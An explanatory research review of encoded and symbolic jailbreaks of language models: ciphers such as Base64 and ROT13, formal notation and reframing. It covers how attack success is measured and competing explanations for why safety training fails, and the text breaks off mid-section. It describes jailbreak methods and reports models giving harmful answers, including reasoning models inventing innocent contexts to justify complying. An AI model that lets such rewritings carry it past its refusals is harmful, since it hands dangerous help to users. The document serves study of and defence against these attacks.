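# Encoded and Symbolic Jailbreaks of Language Models, and the Explanation from Mistaken Context

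## How models learn to refuse, and what an encoded request is

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chatbot train it to answer questions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give an answer its safety training was meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work by pressure or persuasion, but some change little except the form of the request. The user takes a question that the model refuses in plain English and rewrites it as a cipher, a row of symbols or a mathematical problem, and the model answers it.

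A model that answers an encoded harmful request must have recovered its meaning, so it is odd that the model doesn't refuse. One proposed explanation is that the model mistakes the request for part of a different context, such as a puzzle or a proof, where refusals are rare. Judging this explanation requires knowing how models learn to refuse.

### Tokens and pretraining

A model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand, and replaces each with its number on the list. A common word such as "bread" usually has its own token, while a rare string such as "oernq" is split into several. From the sequence of numbers, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the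 reply one token at a time. Nothing in this procedure marks a cipher as a different kind of input from English, and the model's ability to handle either comes from training.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and program code, repeatedly adjusting its internal values so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The web pages include forum posts that hide film endings in a simple letter code, pages that store images as long strings of characters, programming tutorials that print a word beside its encoded form, and plenty of algebra and slang spelling. A model that has learned the rule behind such text predicts it better, so it learns these notations without anyone setting out to teach them.

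### Safety training

After pretraining alone, a model will continue a harmful text about as readily as any other. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations to make it behave as an assistant. Safety training is the part of this that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparison in a simpler procedure, and in a third method an AI compares the answers. According to the paper, training often produces a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

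The leading companies don't publish their safety data, but *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) shows what such data can look like. The paper includes a public dataset of 262,000 pairs of request and reply. Some of the requests are harmful and plainly worded, and others are harmful but disguised in the kinds of ways real chatbot users had tried. The rest are harmless requests that resemble one of these two types. They guard against over-refusal, in which a model learns to refuse harmless requests because of a word like "kill" in "how do I kill a frozen program?" In the paper's experiments, models needed all of these types of data to refuse well without refusing too much, and adding more data kept improving safety.

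Even if each pair were a thousand tokens long, that collection would total about 260 million tokens, a small fraction of what pretraining uses. Safety data of that size can't cover every notation a model has learned to read, so refusal has to generalise to the notations it leaves out, and often it doesn't. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) attributes encoded jailbreaks to weaker safety coverage outside ordinary language. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call this failure mismatched generalisation. They also describe a second failure, competing objectives, in which the aim of being helpful outweighs the aim of refusing.

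### Guards around the model

Many developers supplement the model's own refusals with guards, which are separate classifiers that block text they label unsafe. An input guard screens the request before the model receives it, and an output guard screens the answer before the user does. This kind of filtering was the most widely used defence in commercial products when Mazeika and colleagues wrote. An encoded request may therefore have to get past an input guard, the model's training and an output guard.

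Each can fail separately. A guard that cannot decode a cipher may pass a request that the larger model behind it decodes easily. The resulting difference in what the guard blocks is called the decode gap. An output guard has the same problem when the answer is encoded. Even so, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect systems with guards to be more resilient than bare models. A success rate measured on a bare model is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a guarded product.

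### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injection, which news reports often confuse, usually differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who controls the input directly, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out. In the kind of prompt injection that most worries people who build AI agents, the instructions come from a third party's content. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking, and the page contains a hidden line telling the assistant to recommend one brand of flour. The user has done nothing wrong, and the attacker may never have used the assistant.

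The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Applications are vulnerable to it because they join their own instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt, and current models enforce no security boundary between the two.

The use of "injection" varies somewhat. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also includes a direct form, in which users themselves override the developer's instructions, for example by getting a cookery assistant to write a poem. Writing a poem is permitted in itself, whereas the paper defines a jailbreak as an attack whose goal is something the system may not do for anyone. Attackers can encode either kind of text, but injection concerns whose instructions the model should follow, while jailbreaking concerns whether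 it should answer at all.

### One phrase in three forms

A harmless phrase shows what encoding does to a request.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | bake bread |
| ROT13 | onxr oernq |
| Base64 | YmFrZSBicmVhZA== |

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z", so "bake" becomes "onxr". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original text. Spaces and word lengths don't change.

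Base64 is a standard way to carry data through systems that handle only text, and it was never meant to keep data secret. A computer stores each of these characters as eight binary digits. Base64 regroups the digits in sixes and writes each six as one of 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten numerals, the plus sign and the slash. Three characters therefore become four. For example, the letters "bak" have the codes 98, 97 and 107. Regrouping their binary digits gives 24, 38, 5 and 43, which Base64 writes as Y, m, F and r. The phrase has ten characters, one more than a multiple of three, so two equals signs pad out the last group.

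Both schemes follow fixed, public rules with no key, and pretraining text contains plenty of both, so a capable model can recover "bake bread" directly or write out the decoded words before continuing. Decoding still takes skill, because tokens do not line up with letters and a word's Base64 form depends on its position in the text. For example, "bread" alone becomes YnJlYWQ=, which hardly resembles the end of the encoded "bake bread". A weaker model may get a few letters wrong and answer a different question. A filter that searches for the word "bread" finds nothing in either version. *JailBound* (2026) describes this whole class of attack as hiding the meaning from keyword filters while keeping the text readable to the model.

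### Four families of rewriting

Ciphers are only the most obvious way to change a request's form. The rewritings fall roughly into four families.

| Family | What changes | "Bake bread" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and standard encodings | A rule replaces or rearranges the characters | onxr oernq |
| Substituted symbols and words | Lookalikes, pictures or stand-in words take the place of parts of the text | b4k3 br34d |
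| Formal notation | The request turns into mathematics, logic or code | Find f such that f(flour, water, yeast) = loaf |
| Shifted framing | The words stay readable, but the style, tense, language or speaker changes | The old baker showed her apprentice how she bakes bread |

The boundaries of what counts as an encoded request are a matter of convention. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) group ciphers, emoji noise and language games as prompt rewriting. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of guards, groups encodings with rare languages and ASCII-art letters, and separates them from role-play and hypothetical questions. For the mistaken-context explanation, the important difference is how much the model has to decode. ROT13 hides every word, whereas the sentence about the old baker hides none, so if both get past a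 refusal, unreadable text cannot fully explain why.

### Measuring success

An experiment on jailbreaks needs a list of harmful requests, a way of rewriting them, a model to test and a judge to decide which replies count as harmful. *HarmBench* has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 with text alone and the rest with images. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic so that a model cannot look safe just by refusing everything.

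The usual result is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the judge finds a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for one harmful behaviour *y*, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where the *x*ᵢ are the *N* inputs, *f* is the model, and the judge *c* gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Averaging over behaviours gives the headline percentage.

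That percentage depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Many papers count an attack on a request as successful if any of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts with no improvement in the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless comparisons of success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

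The choice of judge can distort the figure even more. Early studies used string matching, in which a program searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted it as a successful jailbreak if it found none. When Chao and colleagues compared such a judge with three experts, it agreed with them 56.0% of the time and labeled 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. A large language model with a suitable prompt agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time.

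String matching is especially likely to misjudge replies to encoded requests. Given "onxr oernq", a model may reply "bake bread". This decodes the request without answering it, but string matching counts it as a successful jailbreak because it contains no refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found this happening with requests translated into rare languages. Over 50 requests and three small open models, the success rate was 96.0% by string matching and 2.7% by a judge that scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read one model's final replies and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

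Their stricter judge followed a rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A refusal scores 0, and any other reply gets the average of its marks for being specific and convincing, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 1,361 replies that people had also rated, string matching scored an average of 0.484 higher than the human ratings, and the rubric 0.012 higher. String matching scores too high partly because jailbreaks that get past a refusal often make the model less capable, so its answers are vague or garbled.

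Studies disagree about how far to trust the better judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same human labels and found 89.5% accuracy for the StrongREJECT rubric and 92.3% for the best judge, which breaks each harmful question into parts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including one of Mu's six, against 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to chance. That sample was hard, though, because people labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Judges can also miss successful attacks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. A string-matching score for an encoded attack deserves very little weight, and a score from a better judge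 is still an estimate.

Maple and colleagues took more care than most. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then under eleven attacks, and their judge decoded any encoded reply before scoring it. The share of replies judged unsafe rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under the attacks. On a separate set of human-labelled replies, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its error rate in the benchmark must have been lower, since flagging that many safe replies would have pushed the unsafe share far above 18.65%, presumably because the labelled replies were harder to judge.

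Role-play and templates drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and requests inside a structured container such as a data format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings and character tricks were between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. The models may have learned to refuse ciphers, or they may have failed to read them. Maple and colleagues raise the second possibility, but their success rates do not show which explanation is correct. Finding out requires a separate test of decoding, such as sending the same models harmless sentences in the same cipher.

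## The mistaken-context explanation and its rivals

If a model passes such a decoding test in ROT13 but answers harmful requests in that cipher that it refuses in English, poor reading can't be the reason. Something about the encoded form must have changed how the model responded to the meaning.

According to the mistaken-context explanation, the form of a request changes the inferred context, which is the kind of exchange the model behaves as if it were in. A customer's question, a homework problem and a chapter of a novel call for different continuations, so a model learns in pretraining to tell them apart. Refusals are common in some kinds of exchange and rare in others, so the chance of a refusal depends on the inferred context. An encoding preserves the meaning of a request but makes it look like a puzzle or an exercise. The inferred context then differs from the intended context, which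 is what the sender wants and how they will use the answer.

No single author seems to have stated this whole account, which combines several people's ideas. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Xie and colleagues, treats a model's reply as an average over hidden "concepts", weighted by how well each fits the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies similar mathematics to jailbreaks, in which the contents of the prompt shift weight between a safe and a harmful mode. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) traces how a prompt leads the model to represent a scenario internally, which in turn weakens its tendency to refuse. Hussain (2025), in *Beyond Context*, attributes such failures to models' inability to grasp context and intent.

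### The formula

With *x* for the prompt and *c* for a possible context, the proposal is

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_{c}P(\text{refuse}\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

Here *P*(*c* | *x*) is the weight the model gives to context *c* after reading the prompt *x*, and *P*(refuse | *c*, *x*) is its chance of refusing in that context.

In a constructed example, a model can interpret a harmful request in only two ways, as a direct request or as a puzzle. It refuses with probability 0.98 if it treats the request as direct and 0.05 if it treats it as a puzzle. When the request is in plain English, the model gives "direct request" a weight of 0.95, so it refuses 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.05). When the request is in a cipher, that weight falls to 0.10 and the model refuses 14% of the time (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.05), even though its rule for direct requests hasn't changed.

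By Bayes' rule, the evidence must reduce the odds that the request is direct by a factor of 171, from 19:1 to 1:9. A cipher may be strong enough evidence to do this, because people seldom ask for help in ROT13 but often use it for puzzles.

The formula is the law of total probability, which holds for any way of dividing up contexts, so it proves nothing on its own. The same 14% would result if the model still gave "direct request" a weight of 0.95 but its chance of refusing a direct request fell from 0.98 to 0.15, because nobody had trained it to refuse in ROT13. According to the mistaken-context explanation, encoding mainly changes the weights, but a success rate alone can't show whether that is true.

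### Two failures of safety training

If the weights do not change and refusal still fails, the fault looks more like mismatched generalisation, one of two failures that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model can read a request in the given form but never learned to refuse in that form, so it can fail without mistaking the request for something else. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable. For example, GPT-4 could follow Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger won't achieve this.

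Wei and colleagues attribute other jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test on 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% when told to begin its reply with an eager phrase, and to 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. They argue that the model has learned not to refuse harmless instructions, including instructions about how to begin, and that a refusal rarely follows an eager opening in ordinary text. Rules forbidding the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, while the reversed rules worked on none. The instructions in each pair were about equally unusual, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the differences.

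The boundary between these failures and mistaken context is blurry. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies the phrase "for educational purposes" under competing objectives, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same with harmful requests disguised as educational questions. Yet a false claim to be a teacher is a very clear case of shifted context. The phrase "for educational purposes" may make the model more likely to help because it changes the inferred context, in which case both descriptions are right.

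Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies kept the models' weights and training data private. One of their results fits the context account fairly well. Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack they tried, but it also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play. The model seems to have learned to refuse that kind of exchange regardless of the request.

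### Query and concept

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) approach the problem statistically. They divide every prompt into a concept (its information content) and a query (the way of asking). In "Tell me how to bake bread", the concept is baking bread and the rest is the query. Their main assumption is that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only how probable each one is. An attacker may change only the query. ROT13 most naturally counts as a change to the query, since "onxr oernq" carries the same information as "bake bread".

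For a harmful concept, they call a model jailbroken if its harmful answers have a total probability of at least some small threshold *p*. They then prove that an attacker can find a prompt that does this with probability at least

$$1-\gamma_s\,\bigl(1-\Phi(a+\sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon)\bigr)$$

where *n* is the number of possible answers and ε is how far the attacker can shift the answer probabilities by changing the query. The number *a* grows with the number of harmful answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The factor γₛ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to reach. A stronger attacker, or a larger stock of harmful answers, pushes the bound towards 1. Su and colleagues think that stock will always be large, because people can word a harmful answer in countless ways and developers can write only so many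 safe replies.

The paper's claim that jailbreaks are unavoidable depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. The second is that the attacker can shift the probabilities by ε. Because the proof assumes this shift, it doesn't explain why a cipher would cause one. The theorem would hold whether the cipher changed the weights over contexts or safety training had failed to cover the cipher.

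The analysis led to a modest improvement in training. The usual method discourages a model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself, including on harmful prompts. For those prompts, Su and colleagues instead compared the model with the earlier version's answers to a safer wording. The average attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 42.0% to 36.95%, and a general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

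In this framework, harm belongs to the concept and stays the same whatever the query. The framework therefore has difficulty explaining requests whose harm depends on who is asking. Su and colleagues would say that a detail that changes the possible answers belongs partly to the concept, and they concede that cultural, legal and social context affects what counts as harmful. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits prompts into an underlying intent and a surface context, such as wording or format, and argues that refusal should depend only on the intent.

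### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different predictions for four kinds of experiment. Most of the predictions in the table are inferences from the accounts, and their proposers might dispute some of these inferences.

| Experiment | Mistaken context | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives | Query and concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the form alone | Refusal falls if the form suggests an exchange where refusals are rare; equally odd forms can differ | Refusal falls with distance from the safety data, as long as the model can read the text | Little effect without an instruction or task that pulls against refusing | Any change that shifts the answer probabilities can work |
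| State the real context | Refusal largely returns | Little change, unless the statement brings back familiar wording | Refusal may recover, but the opposing pull remains | No fixed prediction |
| Look for internal signs of recognised harm | Signs of a puzzle or story, with harm faint or treated as acceptable | Harm faint, or present without triggering refusal | Harm clear but outweighed | No prediction |
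| Add encoded examples to safety training | Refusal spreads to other forms that suggest the same context | Refusal returns for that encoding and its close relatives | Limited help unless the balance of aims changes | Lower risk, with no guarantee |

Most of the evidence on the effect of stating a request's context comes from plain English. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked iPhone. The model refused 62% of them when the user gave no reason. It refused 33% when the user gave an innocent reason, such as having forgotten the passcode, and 71% when the user gave a bad one, such as wanting to read an ex-partner's messages. The stated context clearly mattered, but innocent reasons had a larger effect, removing about seven refusals while bad ones added about two. The experiment used one small model and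 identified refusals by string matching, so the exact figures don't mean much.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compared openly malicious requests with versions broken into innocent-sounding tasks. Across models, the help given in response to the innocent versions scored an average of 0.86 points higher for actionability. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 1.25 to 2.03. But breaking up a task changes more than its apparent purpose, since each piece may be harmless on its own. Neither experiment used encoded requests. A sharper test would take a request in cipher that a model answers instead of refusing, and add a plain statement of what the sender wants.

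Internal signs of harm are harder to interpret than the table suggests. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's internal perception of harm, which is consistent with mistaken context and some forms of mismatched generalisation. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites research in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal but left the model's judgement of harm intact, which looks more like competing objectives. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that a score can track whether a request is harmful and still fail to predict whether a jailbreak will work. In its results, successful jailbreaks tended to score as less harmful than failed ones.

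Unlike a success rate, the reasoning that some models write out can also distinguish between the accounts. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of such reasoning, has one label for cases where the model recognises that it should refuse but argues for complying anyway. It has another for cases where the model recasts the request as hypothetical, educational or fictional, so that the rule seems not to apply. We would expect the first pattern if competing objectives explained the jailbreak, and the second if mistaken context did.

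### Is "context" just another name for unfamiliar input?

A sceptic could say that the mistaken-context explanation only relabels the observation. Ciphers are rare in safety data, and models refuse requests written in them less often. Saying that the model mistook such a request for a puzzle explains nothing if the only evidence for the mistake is that the model didn't refuse.

The objection succeeds against careless versions of the account. Answering it requires measuring the inferred context separately, or changing the context while holding unfamiliarity fixed. For instance, an experimenter could put the same line of ROT13 under the heading "Today's puzzle" and under "Message from a customer". The cipher is equally unfamiliar in both, so a large difference in refusal would have to come from the setting. A similar test would compare a request in mathematical notation with one recast as a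 problem to solve.

Familiar input offers another way to separate the two ideas, with better evidence. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave reasoning models plainly worded harmful requests. Their base models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but further training on harmless mathematics or programming raised the rate to between 60% and 95%. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning included a step that justified answering, often by inventing a context. One model, asked for a plan to steal shoppers' card details, wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the request suggested that.

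These requests were in ordinary English, the form safety training covers best, so unfamiliar input can't explain the result. The result doesn't clearly support mistaken context either, because in more than 85% of the cases with such a step, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach suspect that the extra training made the models more compliant in general, and that the models then played down the harm in order to comply. If so, the invented context is partly an excuse. It isn't only an excuse, because the internal signal of harm dropped after the model wrote such a sentence, and artificially restoring the signal made the model refuse again.

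*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* supports the same conclusion with a cleaner design. It holds the request fixed while changing the character, the scenario and the closing instructions around it, and finds that the effect of each part depends on the context. This suggests that context matters beyond making the input unfamiliar, at least where the model can read every word. These experiments don't settle whether ciphers also work through context.

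### Requests that really are ambiguous

Another objection is that the model often hasn't misread anything. The bare question about the locked iPhone might come from its owner or from a jealous ex-partner, and even a perfect reader couldn't tell which from the wording. *Into the Gray Zone*, by Hung, Yang and colleagues, makes a related point about specialist knowledge, which has both legitimate and malicious uses, and finds that models refuse less often in a professional setting. A model that answers a chemistry question from someone who sounds like a chemist may be making a reasonable judgment that turns out to be wrong.

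This explanation is right about many borderline requests, and test sets that include them will overstate how often models go wrong. But it doesn't explain the effect of encoding. Writing the iPhone question in ROT13 gives no reason to think the sender owns the phone. If a model refuses the question in English but answers it in ROT13, the question was equally ambiguous both times, so something else made the difference. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why models answer requests that have no plausible innocent reading, which is the kind Yong and Bach set out to use.

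The objection exposes a weakness in the word "mistaken". Some contexts, such as the user having forgotten a passcode, change what an answer will be used for. A puzzle context usually doesn't, because dangerous instructions are just as usable as the solution to a puzzle. A model could correctly recognise a harmful puzzle and still answer it, because it has learned that puzzles get answers. In the constructed example, the fault would then lie in the 0.05 refusal rate for harmful puzzles, not in the weights. If that rate were raised to 0.90, the model would refuse 91% of the time, even though it would still take nine requests in ten for puzzles. Wang and colleagues are in effect asking for this change when they argue that refusal should not vary with surface context.

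### The argument from inner misalignment

If a model can recognise harm and still answer because of the request's form, that raises the question of what it learned from safety training. In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, Andreoletti argued that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment, a failure in which training rewards the right behaviour but the model acquires some other aim that happens to produce that behaviour during training. He also argued against the view that capable models will pick up human values more or less by default because human writing is full of them.

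Andreoletti considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and excludes ambiguous ones. A model trained on most of the internet has enough information to predict that people would condemn answering. The training signal was clear, since no one rewarded such answers, and companies have every reason to fix the problem. Yet for years, simple changes of language, tense or encoding have still gotten models to answer. Andreoletti infers that models never learned the rule "don't help users do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm", only narrower habits that match it on the training examples. Andreoletti concludes that the optimists' prediction has failed, because this value should be at least as easy to learn by default as any other.

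One commenter objected that the argument treats a language model as a single agent, when the model simulates many characters and alignment is a property of a character. A role-play jailbreak would then replace the well-behaved assistant with another character and leave the assistant's values intact. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a similar picture, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which the commenter cites, suggests that training ties models only loosely to that character. Andreoletti accepted much of this but answered that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. Alignment by default would require that a good character be easy to create and that it keep controlling the model's behavior under pressure. Andreoletti argued that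 jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second condition and weaker evidence against the first. The commenter agreed that current models fall short on the second.

Another reply, closer to the mistaken-context explanation, was that someone can fall for a trick without having bad values. A commenter compared the model to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, who destroys a planet in an attack he has been told is a simulation. The defender of the character view added that many jailbreaks tell a story that, if true, would make answering the right thing to do, and that such stories could hardly work on a model with no moral sense. A third participant objected that most jailbreaks don't work by making the model believe something false, and pointed to attacks made of apparent gibberish.

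That objection is strong for encoded requests. Unlike a sob story, which contains a false claim, a line of ROT13 makes no claim, so it can fool the model only by resembling other text. If a resemblance is enough to make a model drop a rule about serious harm, the rule was not very firmly established. However, the post's premise that the model knows it is doing wrong is less certain than it looks. The models Yong and Bach studied usually recognised the harm, but Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks weaken this recognition.

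In the same thread, the defender of the character view cited a theorem by Wolf and colleagues as showing that a suitable prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another commenter noted that the existence of a harmful input doesn't make defence hopeless. Every password-protected system has an input that unlocks it, and its security depends on making that input hard to find. The same caution applies to the theorem of Su and colleagues, which has no term for the difficulty of finding a harmful input.

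Inner misalignment and mistaken context are less opposed than they appear in the thread. "Refuse when someone asks directly for something harmful" is the kind of narrow habit Andreoletti describes, and a model with that habit would fail whenever a harmful request didn't look direct. The mistaken-context explanation would then describe which habit the model learned, and calling the model misaligned would be a judgement about how far that habit falls short of the rule.

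## Ciphers and standard encodings

A cipher's success rate as a jailbreak depends on both how well the model decodes it and how readily the model refuses the decoded request, so testing the rival explanations requires measuring the two separately.

### From code to reply

To answer an encoded request, a model has to recognise the scheme, recover the meaning and choose a response. If the user wants the reply in the same code, the model also has to encode its answer. An observer can't always see these steps, because the model may not write them out.

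Apart from ROT13 and Base64, the codes that appear most often in experiments include the following.

| Code | Rule | "bake bread" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, shift of three | Each letter moves three places along the alphabet | ednh euhdg |
| Atbash | The alphabet runs backwards, so "a" becomes "z" | yzpv yivzw |
| Morse code | Dots and dashes stand for letters | -... .- -.- . / -... .-. . .- -.. |
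| ASCII | Each character becomes its standard code number | 98 97 107 101 32 98 114 101 97 100 |
| Vigenère, with the keyword "tea" | The shift changes from letter to letter, following the keyword | uekx frxed |

Morse code is easy to recognise, and Base64 can often be recognised by the equals signs at the end. Letter ciphers are harder to tell apart. ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with a shift of thirteen, and a model that tries to undo "onxr" with a shift of three gets "lkuo" instead of "bake". A model that fails to decode the text may reply that it doesn't understand.

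To recover the meaning of an encoded request, a model must decode many characters accurately. If it decoded each character correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a 100-character request entirely right only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% per character, it would do so 90% of the time. Models can correct some errors from context, since "bakf bread" has only one sensible reading, but a small gain in accuracy per character can still make an unreadable code readable. Where context doesn't help, a model that misreads the request will answer a different one.

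The rival explanations disagree about how the model chooses a response after decoding the request. It can refuse the request, answer it, or do neither, for instance by only translating it into English. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) divides safety into two dimensions and places the failure to refuse a decoded request in the first, which should have detected the harmful intent and signaled it to the second.

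When a model replies in code, it faces all the difficulties of spelling again in its own text. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) sorted the common failures of such attacks into stock refusals, unhelpful replies that mostly repeated the question, and incoherent text. Only the refusals result from safety training. In the other cases the model is harmless because it isn't capable enough, so a better model would remove that protection.

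Put as a formula, the chance of a usable harmful answer is

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{decode})\times P(\text{comply}\mid\text{decode})\times P(\text{encode reply}\mid\text{comply})$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model may reply in plain language. Suppose that two models each comply with 40% of the harmful requests they decode. The weaker one decodes 10% of requests and manages to encode half of its answers, so it succeeds 2% of the time. The stronger one decodes 95% and encodes 90%, so it succeeds 34% of the time. It looks seventeen times as unsafe, although the two are equally willing to refuse. The middle factor is the one that matters for the mistaken-context explanation. Experimenters seldom report it, but some of them report enough to estimate it.

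### Base64 and ROT13 in 2023

Wei and colleagues took some of the earliest careful measurements, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their 32 harmful requests came from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used, so the companies had had a chance to train against them. The researchers read every reply and labelled it as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. The unclear label included replies from models that hadn't understood, which separates inability from refusal. The table gives the three percentages in that order.

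| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Base64 request, Base64 reply | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Base64 request only | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| Base64 reply only | 6 / 94 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 9 / 91 |
| ROT13 | 16 / 22 / 62 | 3 / 6 / 91 | – |

When both request and reply were in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers, but it also rarely refused. It avoided harm because it couldn't follow the code, and the same was true of Claude v1.3 in ROT13. GPT-4 could follow ROT13 some of the time. Of its 32 replies in ROT13, about 20 were unclear, seven were refusals and five were harmful. Roughly two in five of the clear replies were therefore harmful, compared with one in three in Base64. The sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful, but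 the comparison does suggest that ROT13 had a lower success rate because GPT-4 read it poorly, not because it was better at refusing.

GPT-4 also refused two-thirds of the requests in Base64. Its safety training in ordinary language had largely carried over to the encoding, though not reliably, so it is too strong to claim that the model has no safeguards outside ordinary language.

Encoding both the request and the reply in Base64 worked far better than encoding either alone. On GPT-4, it produced about eleven harmful answers, compared with three when only the request was encoded and two when only the reply was. Wei and colleagues judged encoding the request to be more important, but the evidence for this is weak, since the difference on GPT-4 was a single answer and the order was reversed on Claude v1.3. They took the benefit of an encoded reply as evidence that the opening of a model's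 answer helps determine whether it refuses. The mistaken-context explanation would predict the same result, because an exchange entirely in Base64 also looks less like a normal conversation.

When Wei and colleagues combined Base64 with two techniques that discourage refusals, its success rate rose to 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3. They also found that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, but suggested that GPT-5 might.

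### Whole conversations in cipher

A few weeks later, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, carried out the whole conversation in cipher. Their method, CipherChat, gave the model the role of a cipher expert, explained the cipher and showed it three encoded harmful exchanges. The request that followed and the model's reply were both in the cipher, and a simple program decoded the reply. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 requests in each of eleven categories of harm, in English and Chinese. GPT-4 judged the replies, and human checks found its verdicts 96.3% accurate on requests about crime.

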